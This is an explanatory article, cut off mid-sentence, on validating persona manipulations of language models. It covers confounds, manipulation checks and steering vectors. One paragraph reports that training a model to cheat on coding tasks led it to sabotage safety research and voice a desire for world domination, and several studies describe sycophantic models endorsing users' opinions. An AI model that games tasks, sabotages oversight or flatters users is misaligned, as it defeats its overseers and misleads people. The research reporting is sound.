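# Validating manipulated model personas as instruments in AI behaviour experiments

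## What a persona manipulation is and why it needs validating

A persona manipulation is a change to an AI language model meant to make it show more of a character trait, such as warmth, agreeableness or appetite for risk, in one condition of an experiment than in another. The researcher compares the conditions and attributes any difference in behaviour to the trait. Validation means checking whether that attribution is right.

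A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by picking one piece after another. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. A persona is the character the model displays in a given setting, either by default or because someone induced it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the early training leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and that the later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user talks to something like a character in a story the model writes, and a researcher can change that character without building a new model.

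Researchers commonly manipulate a persona by prompting, steering or fine-tuning the model. Prompting gives the model a written instruction, usually in the system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's first message. In steering, the researcher adds a steering vector, a direction associated with the trait, to the model's internal activations while it runs. These activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer on the way to the next word. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies already use fine-tuning to give a customer-service bot a consistent tone of voice.

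Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compare the three methods in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. They write the model as a function f(c, w), where c is the context it receives and w is the text it has produced so far. Prompting changes c, fine-tuning changes f, and steering replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + βv/‖v‖, where v is the steering vector and β sets the strength.

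### Traits, constructs and scores

Many persona experiments take their traits from the Big Five, the personality model that describes people by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness covers cooperation, trust, sympathy and a preference for avoiding conflict. A trait is a disposition that is supposed to show across many situations, so one polite reply is weak evidence of agreeableness.

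Agreeableness is a construct, a theoretical attribute that an experimenter wants to change or measure but cannot observe directly. The experimenter has only a prompt meant to raise it and a score meant to reflect it, and either can fail to do so. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and a shorter one, and warned that a high agreeableness score can mislead in two ways. The model's answers may be inconsistent across the questionnaire, and even if they are consistent, the model may not behave agreeably in other tasks. Psychologists have standards for both problems, and for the parallel problem of whether a manipulation changes what it is supposed to change.

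### Two versions of one model

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether agreeableness stops a model from correcting people. She writes two system prompts for the same model, one describing the assistant as kind, warm and sympathetic, the other as unkind, cold and harsh. Both versions receive the same 500 messages, each containing a factual error. One message, for example, asks for help planning a weekend in "Australia's capital, Sydney". The researcher then measures the share of replies that correct the error. If the disagreeable version corrected 84% of the errors and the agreeable version 66%, that would not by itself show that agreeableness caused the difference.

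The prompts may also have changed other things, such as the length of the replies. A curt reply may contain little except the correction, while a chatty one may discuss the opera house and never mention Canberra. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added a single sentence, such as "Please be outgoing in your response", to the prompts of three models and compared the results with unstyled replies. The outgoing replies were typically longer in more than 70% of comparisons, and the concise and efficient ones in fewer than 21%. Other qualities changed too. An LLM judge (a language model used to score another's text) found the concise replies more expert than the unstyled ones only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

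A persona prompt's effect need not come from response length. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) prompted models for agreeableness and extraversion and had them debate exam questions. Extraversion had its clearest effect on the length of the models' justifications. Agreeableness consistently affected whose answer prevailed, with influence moving towards the less agreeable side. Because a result for one trait is weak evidence about another, a researcher has to count the words in responses to the specific prompts being used.

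Tone and certainty are harder to count. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the personality instruction separately from the manner of writing. It reports that the manner of writing played a central role in how agreeable and conscientious the text appeared, whereas the personality instruction dominated for openness and neuroticism. A model that seems more agreeable may therefore just be writing in a softer register. Softer wording also affects the outcome measure. If the agreeable version writes that the user "may want to double-check the capital", a lenient grader will count that as a correction but a strict one won't.

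A persona can also change how often a model refuses. A refusal usually corrects nothing, so a version that refuses more often will seem to let more errors through. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, early in a conversation, models with an assigned persona refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones more often than the same models without a persona. However, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability in 16 models, and found that personas affected refusals less in more capable models. They think earlier work overestimated such effects. Their personas were demographic, though, and did not tell the models to be cold and harsh.

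The two versions may also differ in what they take the task to be. "Be harsh" can turn a request for travel advice into a role-play in which the model is supposed to catch the user out. *The persona selection model*, a short account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The desire for world domination disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. A persona prompt is also an explicit request, so the behaviour it produces may be closer to acting a part.

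In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), steering a model away from an unwanted trait after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also made the model less capable in general. A model steered towards agreeableness might therefore miss the Sydney error because it has become worse at geography.

An off-target change is a change in any attribute other than the target trait. It is a confound if it could itself produce the difference in the outcome. Here, a higher refusal rate is probably a confound, while more frequent exclamation marks are probably harmless.

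Even without a confound, the 18-point gap may come almost entirely from one of the two prompts. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) used the same kind of adjectives and found that prompts for low agreeableness had large effects, while prompts for high agreeableness had little. Its explanation is that developers already train models to be cooperative, which leaves little room to push them further. If so, the 18-point gap mostly reflects the effect of telling a model to be disagreeable.

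### Whose behaviour is the outcome?

In the Sydney experiment, the outcome is the model's own behaviour. Researchers use the same design to study risk-taking, deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. The closest published case is *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026). It gave 13 small open-weight models 275 personas, scored each persona for agreeableness with a questionnaire, and recorded how often the persona endorsed opinions that users put to it. In 9 of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas endorsed these opinions more often.

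Other experiments manipulate the model to see how people react. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 participants each talk to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Overall, the chatbot's personality did not affect decisions to donate, but it did affect what people thought and felt. Participants found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to give more after talking to them.

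The manipulation needs to change different things in these two designs. If the claim is about the model's own behaviour, the manipulation should change a disposition that shapes what the model does, and a change of tone alone is a nuisance. If the claim is about how participants respond to the chatbot, the manipulation needs to change their impression of it, and tone is part of how the trait comes across because participants have only the text to go on. Tone can still introduce confounds in this second design. Genç and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an assertive tone changed both how confident a system seemed and how many factual errors people thought it made. Participants who distrust a "dominant" chatbot may therefore be reacting to the errors they think they saw.

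### Three questions that get confused

Researchers often answer only one of three questions about a manipulation but write as if they had answered all three. The questions are whether the manipulation made the two versions differ in agreeableness, whether it changed anything else, and whether the difference in corrections results from the difference in agreeableness.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) shows that a persona prompt can change the intended trait and others too. The researchers prompted a model to be extraverted or introverted and gave it a Big Five questionnaire ten times in each condition. On a five-point scale, the extraverted version averaged 5.00 for extraversion and the introverted version 1.27. The gap is 15.44 standard deviations, which is extremely large by the standards of research on people, in large part because the extraverted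 version scored exactly 5.00 every time. Of the other four traits, agreeableness, conscientiousness and open-mindedness rose with extraversion, while negative emotionality fell.

This result is defensible if the claim is about how extraverted characters behave, because the same traits tend to go together in people, and a realistic extravert ought to be a bit more agreeable. But it doesn't show that extraversion itself changed the outcome, since the added agreeableness could have done so.

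Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested the same gap more directly. They define selective persona control as changing the target attribute without altering those the experiment means to hold fixed. They switched a simulated user from liking risk to disliking it, then asked which of two phone cases the user would pick, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. In all 13 models, switching a target attribute shifted such unrelated choices. This is unsurprising when the prompt doesn't mention colour, but in five open-weight models they also stated that the user had no preference, and between 37.7% and 76.3% of 477 test scenarios still shifted by more than their threshold (roughly, a change of 15 percentage points in the probability of choosing one option). Stating this did not weaken the effect on risky choices.

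The leak also distorted the result a researcher would publish. Ren and colleagues had the personas choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and gave the funds brochures in randomly assigned colours. Switching the persona from low to high risk raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by an average of 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, and by 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. Some models with large gaps between the two colour arrangements had correctly reported, when asked, that the user had no colour preference.

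A manipulation can also fail by having no effect. A model that ignores the persona prompt will keep its colour choices perfectly stable, so Ren and colleagues measure both the effect on the target and the stability of everything else.

Whether the outcome results from the target is a separate question, as the sycophancy study by Shah and colleagues shows. The correlation between agreeableness and endorsement was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. Yet that model's sycophancy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.05 with a persona and 0.36 without one. Adding a persona lowered the score by far more than the personas differed among themselves (their standard deviation was 0.08). Agreeableness may well explain how the personas rank, but it cannot explain this drop, and it would be wrong to say that agreeable personas make the model more sycophantic than the ordinary assistant.

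### What random assignment leaves open

Experimenters normally deal with confounds by random assignment. Here, they can randomly assign messages to the two versions of the model so that neither gets systematically harder ones. When the outcome is the model's own behaviour, they can instead send every message to both versions. Either method balances the messages, but it doesn't remove any of the differences between the two versions' prompts.

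Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, analyse this problem in experiments where people receive texts, images or videos. The researcher wants to measure the effect of one attribute, such as profanity in a social media post, but posts with profanity also tend to be about different subjects from posts without it. This confounding comes from the treatments and arises "even in a randomized experiment".

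In notation close to theirs, let μ(a, φ) be the average outcome for texts that have the attribute (a = 1) or lack it (a = 0) and whose other features are φ. Let P₁(φ) and P₀(φ) be how common those other features are in the two groups of texts. The plain difference between the group averages then splits into two sums:

Σ [μ(1, φ) − μ(0, φ)] P₁(φ) + Σ μ(0, φ) [P₁(φ) − P₀(φ)]

The sum on the left is the effect of the attribute with the other features held equal. The sum on the right is confounding, which is zero if the other features are equally common in both groups or don't affect the outcome.

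The same arithmetic applies to the Sydney experiment if φ stands for the reply length each prompt produces. Suppose agreeableness has no effect, and the model corrects the error in 90% of short replies and 60% of long ones. If the agreeable version writes long replies 80% of the time and the disagreeable version does so 20% of the time, they correct 66% and 84% of errors respectively. Reply length then accounts for the whole 18-point gap. Running 50,000 messages instead of 500 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of length.

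Shah and colleagues balanced the questions by giving every persona the same 4,950 prompts, but the personas differed in more than agreeableness. Each was a description of 50 to 100 words giving a background, an occupation, personality tendencies and a communication style. They ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, so occupation and communication style varied along with agreeableness.

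Ben-Michael and Branson point to two limits of trying to solve this by writing prompts that differ only in the target trait. Results from tightly matched texts may hold only for those few texts. Also, no two texts can be identical in every respect except the trait, because whether a text has the trait depends on what it says. Researchers therefore have to list the features to hold equal, and the estimate will include any effects of those they leave out. If they equalise reply length and refusals in the Sydney experiment but forget certainty, they will measure the combined effect of agreeableness and certainty.

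## What psychology requires of an experimental manipulation

Psychologists worked on the problem of overlooked features in tests before they took it up in experiments. An employer who tests job applicants with wooden blocks only cares whether the scores predict good work, and can check this later against how well the people hired do the job. The designer of an anxiety test can't check it this way, because there is no perfect measure of anxiety to compare it with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains that the designer has to defend such a test by finding out which constructs account for the differences in people's scores.

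In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Anyone who uses X only to predict sweating needs no further evidence. But anyone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address another explanation, which is that X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. Further results can help distinguish the two. X also correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers say he is, and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking. Neither correlation would be expected if X measured ambition. X is also almost unrelated to social class and vocational aims, whereas a test of ambition should correlate with both.

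Cronbach and Meehl use "nomological network" for the interlocking laws, or expected relationships, in which a construct occurs. These laws can relate the construct to observations, the construct to other constructs, or observations to each other. At least some must involve observations, or no result could count against the theory. The researcher also has to state the network explicitly. If Ann uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and Bob includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces Bob that a test measures aggressiveness may convince Ann that it doesn't.

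For the agreeableness prompts in the Sydney experiment, the network might include the predictions that an agreeable assistant gives way in disputes and softens its criticism, but knows as much geography as a disagreeable one. It can't include the prediction that an agreeable assistant corrects fewer errors, because that is the hypothesis under test.

Validity in this sense comes in degrees. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with an imperfect laboratory measure of creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively estimate that at least 36% of that variation reflects creativity. On these figures, the share that reflects creativity is between 36% and 84%.

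### Separating the trait from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so two measures can agree just because they share a method. They therefore ask for convergent validity (different measures of one trait agree) and discriminant validity (measures of different traits don't agree too much). Checking both takes at least two traits and two methods, and the multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of all the correlations among the resulting measures.

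One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren from 1934. The children's classmates rated them on several traits, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. These are the correlations for courtesy and "school drive":

| | Courtesy, classmates | School drive, classmates | Courtesy, word test | School drive, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
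| School drive, classmates | 0.76 | (0.89) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| School drive, word test | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.27 | (0.36) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is. Convergent validity depends on the correlations between different measures of the same trait, which are weak, at 0.13 for courtesy and 0.16 for school drive. Both should at least be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.14 and 0.12. The school drive correlation is slightly higher than these, but the courtesy correlation is not higher than both. Classmates' ratings of a child's school drive predict the courtesy score on the word test slightly better than their ratings of courtesy do.

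The same-trait correlations should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method, but here they fall far short. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and school drive correlate at 0.76, which is almost as high as the reliability of the courtesy ratings. Apparently the classmates rated each child on every trait according to one overall opinion. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and an LLM judge that scores one reply for several traits could easily produce one. Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used, needs at least three traits.

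Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content is a nuisance to most testers, but a researcher studying acquiescence wants to measure it.

### From tests to manipulations

A persona prompt has the same weakness as a test, because it includes features unrelated to the trait. The same matrix can be used for prompts, with effects in place of correlations. Suppose switching from the disagreeable to the agreeable prompt raises a model's agreeableness by 2.0 standard deviations on a questionnaire and by 0.5 in judges' ratings of its conduct, and raises its extraversion by 1.5 and 0.6 on the same measures. The prompt then changed extraversion slightly more than agreeableness in conduct, despite its large effect on agreeableness in the questionnaire.

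Cronbach and Meehl used manipulations to validate tests. Some psychologists thought that people who feel personally involved in a task remember more of what they left unfinished. To support using recall as a measure of involvement, an experimenter would give instructions meant to induce involvement and see whether recall changed. That procedure assumes that the instructions work, whereas a manipulation check assumes that the measure works. A researcher with a new prompt and a doubtful questionnaire therefore can't use each to validate the other. This problem is common because few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown, as Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*.

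Their remarks on coaching suggest a solution. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the higher score supports the test's validity, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. There is the same reason to doubt a persona prompt that changes only questionnaire answers.

Some experiments don't need to establish construct validity. Schabram, Myers and Hardin's *Manipulation in Organizational Research* distinguishes treatments, which interest the researcher in themselves, from primes, which researchers use only to vary a state they are interested in. A company that wants to know whether its new system prompt leads to fewer corrections is testing a treatment, and can just compare the new prompt with the old one. It needs to establish construct validity only if it claims that a change in the model's agreeableness caused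 the difference.

### How often psychologists meet the standard

Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, examined how experimenters justify their manipulations. Following a preregistered plan, they coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in the field. Researchers had created the vast majority for the study at hand without first validating them. Only a minority had a pilot test or a manipulation check. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, which summarises the audit, reports that one third had a manipulation check.

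Most of the manipulation checks asked participants a single question, such as how angry they felt, and few met Chester and Lasko's criteria for validation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, experimenters both tested the manipulation, with a pilot or a check, and cited evidence for its validation in only 9% of cases. Roughly two fifths of the manipulations relied on face validity alone, meaning that they looked as though they should work.

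The manipulations may still have worked. Chester says in VCU News' *An untested foundation?* that their validity is unknown. The audit also covers only one year of one journal. Still, people who run experiments on language models can hardly expect to do better by default, since a persona prompt takes a minute to write and is easy to improvise in the same way.

Chester and Lasko recommend that experimenters validate a manipulation before using it, with validated checks, and standardise how they carry it out. They also recommend estimating the size and duration of its effects, and measuring those effects on several constructs in the nomological network. The last recommendation matters most for personas, because it is the only one that would reveal an agreeableness prompt that works mainly by making the model extraverted.

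### The dispute over manipulation checks

Some psychologists doubt that more checks would help. Sigall and Mills argued in 1998 that a manipulation check provides almost no evidence about construct validity. *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) restates the argument case by case. If only agreeableness could explain why the agreeable version corrects fewer errors, a passed check adds no support and a failed one doesn't undo the result. If reply length could also explain it, a passed check shows that agreeableness changed, but length could still account for the whole difference. A failed check may only mean that the questionnaire is bad.

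Sigall and Mills conceded that a manipulation check can help explain a null result. If the two versions correct equally many errors, for example, a passed check suggests that the hypothesis was wrong rather than that the prompts were too weak. Fayant and colleagues barely accept even this, because the check may have measured something that only correlates with agreeableness.

They also worry that checks give researchers false confidence. At a conference in 2016, they asked 101 researchers to judge an experiment on whether likeable speakers are more persuasive. Researchers who read that the experiment included a successful check were somewhat more certain of its conclusion (5.1 against 4.5 on a ten-point scale). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15), so the survey doesn't settle whether checks mislead researchers. About 78% called a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory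 experiment.

Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, object to manipulation checks for a different reason, namely that asking people about their state can change it. They describe an experiment in which sadness lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not if the experimenters first asked them about their feelings. In other experiments, the ease of remembering something affected later judgements only when participants had first rated how easy it was. Yet Hauser and colleagues found 204 articles with a check in five journals, and 88% of them used a verbal check and always put it at the same point in the procedure.

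How much a manipulation check affects the results probably depends on what it asks. *No Harm in Checking* (Kane and Barabas, 2018) recommends asking participants factual questions about the material they just read. Across four replication studies, the placement of these questions barely changed the treatment effects, according to the summary *Factual Checks Reveal Attention*. But factual questions only establish that people paid attention, and Hauser and colleagues' concerns apply most strongly to the checks that can confirm a change of mood or attitude.

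#### Why mediation analysis doesn't settle it

*An alternative approach to analysis of mental states in experimental social cognition* proposes going beyond comparing average manipulation check scores to test whether the change in the measured state caused the outcome. A common method is mediation analysis, which tests whether the manipulation still predicts the outcome once the check score is held constant. If it no longer does, the manipulation seems to affect the outcome through that state. Hauser and colleagues reply that anything unmeasured that correlates with the check score could be responsible instead.

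The figures from the Sydney experiment show how this can go wrong. There, agreeableness had no effect, and the model corrected 90% of errors in short replies and 60% in long ones. Suppose an LLM judge does the check and rates every long reply as agreeable and every short one as disagreeable. Both versions then correct 60% of errors in replies rated agreeable and 90% in those rated disagreeable. The 18-point gap between the versions disappears when the rating is held constant, so a researcher using mediation analysis would attribute the gap to agreeableness, even though it was entirely due to length.

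*On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* recommends instrumental-variables analysis for estimating the effect of the internal state rather than of the manipulation. The simplest version divides the manipulation's effect on the outcome by its effect on the state. If the agreeable prompt lowers corrections by 18 percentage points and raises agreeableness by 3 points on a questionnaire, each additional point of agreeableness is estimated to lower corrections by 6 percentage points. The method is useful when a manipulation works only partly or only on some people. But it assumes that the prompt affects corrections only through agreeableness, and that assumption is in doubt here.

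#### The case for better checks

Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, goes further than other critics of manipulation checks. He argues that the checks are at best uninformative and more likely weaken the test of a causal hypothesis. He recommends that experimenters find out how specific a manipulation is, try to cast doubt on rival explanations, prefer theories that make risky predictions, and compare explanations with one another instead of judging one alone.

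Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, think experimenters need to establish that a manipulation changed the intended variable, because an experiment in which x never changed can't test whether a change in x causes a change in y. They defend diagnostic checks rather than the usual kind. A diagnostic check shows that the manipulation changed the intended variable and also rules out unwanted effects on other variables. Of the 175 studies they coded from one section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018, only about 5% attempted a diagnostic check.

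Their argument rests on a formula from probability theory. The odds in favour of a hypothesis after seeing some data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

p(data | hypothesis true) / p(data | hypothesis false)

Agreeableness and reply length are the two competing explanations in the Sydney experiment. One prompt tells the model to be kind and the other tells it to be unkind, so its questionnaire answers will almost certainly differ whichever explanation is right. If the probability of a difference is 0.95 under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and passing the check leaves the odds unchanged, as Sigall and Mills said.

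Now the researcher compares the length of the replies and finds no difference. This result might have a 50% chance if agreeableness explains the gap, but perhaps only 5% if length does, since equal lengths would then be a fluke. The odds therefore shift tenfold (0.50/0.05) towards agreeableness.

On this reading, the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gruijters' test of specificity and the discriminant part of Fiedler and colleagues' diagnostic check require much the same evidence. The camps still disagree mostly about whether the target is worth measuring as well. It is worth measuring for personas, because a model that ignores the prompt will also show no unwanted changes.

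The trait named in the prompt may also be a special case of a broader property that causes the effect. Fiedler and colleagues compare this to the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, which fits the rule "double each time" but also fits "any increasing numbers". In some experiments, thinking about death makes people more politically conservative. Interrupting people in the middle of a task may do the same, and if so, the cause could be a general sense of incompleteness. Likewise, "be kind, warm and sympathetic" might change a model's corrections only because it asks for a pleasant character, and "be cheerful" might have the same effect.

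As an alternative to manipulation checks, Fayant and colleagues recommend using several different manipulations of the same construct, each with its own irrelevant features. If a prompt, a steering vector and a fine-tuned model all reduce corrections, a quirk of the prompt's wording can't explain all three results. But if all three also lengthen the replies, reply length could still explain them.

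Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that no check can cover every possible side effect, and ask researchers to rule out those that matter for the competing theories. They don't require a check in every experiment, and they would move intrusive checks to a pilot study or an extra condition. This answers much of Hauser and colleagues' criticism.

### Why dropping failures creates bias

Many researchers use manipulation checks to decide whose data to keep, for example by leaving out participants who didn't notice that the chatbot was warm. This can bias the comparison, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only as long as everyone stays in them, and the manipulation itself can affect who fails the check.

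Excluding participants who fail a manipulation check can create a false effect, even when the same share fails in each group. For example, 100 people might talk to a warm chatbot and 100 to a cold one, then rate their trust in it from 0 to 10. Half of each group are trusting people who give it an 8, and half are wary people who give it a 4. Warmth makes no difference, so both groups average 6. As a check, the researchers ask everyone whether the chatbot was warm. In the warm group, 20 wary people say it wasn't and fail. In the cold group, 20 trusting people say it was and fail. Without them, the warm group averages 6.5 and the cold group 5.5, a one-point difference that warmth did not cause.

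Regrouping participants by their answers causes the same problem. Hauser and colleagues describe how, when threats of electric shock failed to make participants reliably anxious, the psychologist Stanley Schachter sorted them by how anxious they said they were and found a relationship that hadn't appeared when he compared the randomly assigned groups. But people who report more anxiety may differ in many other ways, so this kind of comparison shows only a correlation.

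The safe course is to keep everyone in the main analysis. Researchers can also screen for attention before the manipulation, when it can't yet influence who passes, but the results then apply only to attentive people. The screening itself may also change how participants behave. Hauser and colleagues cite a finding that people who had just passed a common attention check spent more time on later reasoning problems and answered more reflectively.

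Researchers risk the same mistake in experiments on models when they discard replies that "broke character". Suppose both versions in the Sydney experiment correct 75 of 100 errors, and a judge rejects 30 of the agreeable version's corrections as too blunt to be agreeable. The 70 replies that remain contain 45 corrections, or 64%. The agreeable version now seems to correct fewer errors than the other, but only because the researcher discarded 30 of its corrections.

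### Which objections apply to models

Reactivity largely disappears when the outcome is the model's own behaviour. A researcher can give one copy of the model the persona prompt and a questionnaire, and another copy the same prompt and the message about Sydney. As long as no memory passes between the sessions, the questionnaire can't affect the correction. The researcher can also copy a conversation after twenty turns, run the check on one copy and continue the experiment with the other. Psychologists can't copy their participants, so they argue about where in the procedure the check should go.

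Hauser and colleagues' objection still fully applies when an experiment measures how people react to the model, because asking participants how warm the chatbot seemed may change how much they trust it. A separate group can rate the chatbot instead, but their ratings show only how warm it seems to people on average.

Manipulation checks have another weakness that is worse with models than with people. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* warns that some checks show only that participants correctly recalled an event involving a feeling, not that they felt it during the experiment. A model with "you are kind and sympathetic" in its prompt can score high on a kindness questionnaire by repeating its instructions. Running the questionnaire in a fresh session doesn't help, because that session has the same prompt.

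Copying the model doesn't remove rival explanations either. Fong and Grimmer, like Ben-Michael and Branson, find that random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of one attribute of a text. They conclude that researchers need the kind of assumptions they would make in a study without randomisation. To find out whether length or certainty caused the missing corrections, the researcher still has to measure or control them.

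## Building the manipulation with prompts, steering vectors or fine-tuning

Researchers have less to measure or control afterwards when a manipulation changes little besides the trait. Prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning each have different side effects, so the choice of method determines which rival explanations researchers have to address.

### Prompts

Many persona prompts are lists of adjectives, like "kind, warm and sympathetic" in the Sydney experiment. The model then has to infer what the adjectives imply for the task, which seems to work better for some traits than for others. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared single-adjective prompts with longer, model-written descriptions of the same trait. An LLM judge rated how strongly Llama 3 8B expressed each pole of a trait, from 1 to 5, and the researchers added the two ratings to get a score out of 10. For agreeableness,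 the adjective scored 9.72 and the description 9.68. For openness, the adjective scored 6.31 and the description 9.21.

A longer description makes the trait clearer, but every added sentence can change something else. For example, "takes time to explain things gently" would probably lengthen the replies, and "avoids contradicting people" is practically an instruction not to correct the Sydney error.

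Researchers can also grade a prompt's intensity, with words such as "slightly" and "extremely" or with numbers. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) describes Big5-Scaler, a method that puts numerical trait levels into the prompt. Most traits came through more strongly this way than with word lists or descriptions. Neuroticism was weak with every kind of prompt, probably because developers train models not to sound anxious or angry. Grading lets researchers check whether an effect they attribute to agreeableness grows as agreeableness does, as it should. But the step from "slightly kind" to "very kind" may be much bigger than the step from "very" to "extremely", so researchers have to measure the trait at each level.

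The opposite pole of a trait needs similar care. In the Sydney experiment, the counterpart of "sympathetic" is "harsh" rather than "unsympathetic". "Harsh" describes a way of criticising people, and a model prompted to criticise will probably point out that Sydney isn't the capital. A third, neutral condition would show which pole produces the effect. An empty system prompt is not enough on its own, because it removes the persona instruction as well as the trait. A neutral instruction of the same length and form is a better comparison, and running both takes little extra work.

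Even a carefully worded prompt can miss its target. *Memory Inception* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a Big Five questionnaire before and after several manipulations, and recorded how far the target trait moved and how far the other traits drifted. These are its results for prompts and for steering vectors made by contrasting two sets of texts:

| Target trait | Prompt: change in target | Prompt: drift in other traits | Vector: change in target | Vector: drift in other traits |
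|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.6 | 0.350 | +0.3 | 0.050 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 | 0.625 | +0.4 | 0.025 |
| Extraversion | +1.9 | 0.350 | +0.1 | 0.225 |

The conscientiousness prompt changed the other traits about twice as much as it changed conscientiousness. The conscientiousness vector was far more selective, but the extraversion vector barely changed extraversion and changed the other traits more. The comparison slightly favours prompts because a prompted model can repeat its instructions when answering the questionnaire.

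### Steering vectors

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations in two sets of texts. To make one for agreeableness, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. She writes pairs of system prompts, one eliciting agreeableness and the other suppressing it.
2. The model answers the same questions under both prompts, and she records its activations at a chosen layer.
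3. She averages the activations over the agreeable replies, and separately over the disagreeable ones.
4. She subtracts the second average from the first, which gives the vector v.
5. She removes the prompts and adds v to the activations while the model writes new replies.

In symbols, with h for the activations at that layer:

v = mean(h in agreeable replies) − mean(h in disagreeable replies)

h' = h + αv

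The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the model towards the opposite trait. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations average (3, 1) for agreeable replies and (1, 2) for disagreeable ones, then v is the difference, (2, −1). With α = 0.5, adding αv changes an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5).

Anthropic's persona-vector pipeline automates most of this. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide for an LLM judge. Researchers use half the questions to build the vector and the other half to test it. Feng and colleagues used the pipeline to build ten vectors in Qwen2.5 7B, one for each pole of the Big Five traits. For the trait "consistent", the low pole of openness, one prompt told the model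 to prefer established methods and avoid experimental ideas, and the opposing prompt told it to do the reverse. One question asked how to organise a team's workflow.

A steering vector can induce a trait without an instruction that names it, so the model has no such instruction to repeat. But the vector is still computed from prompted replies. If "be harsh" also made the model terse or led it to role-play, the average activations of those replies will reflect that too.

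The choice of layer can determine whether a vector works. Feng and colleagues tried five layers at the same strength. Their "careless" vector raised judged carelessness to 84.4 out of 100 at layer 20, but to no more than 17.5 at the other four.

The choice of activations to average also matters, though researchers disagree about which are best. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, used the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text, with 5,000 high and 5,000 low examples per trait. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait score. Vectors from the last token of the prompt did not steer reliably, while averages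 over the whole prompt worked best. A researcher therefore has to test these choices on her own model, preferably with questions she won't use in the experiment.

### Contaminated contrast sets

Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from one reply to the next, but it keeps every systematic difference between the two sets. Suppose that agreeableness moves the activations along a direction a, and that writing a long reply moves them along a direction b. If the effects simply add up, then:

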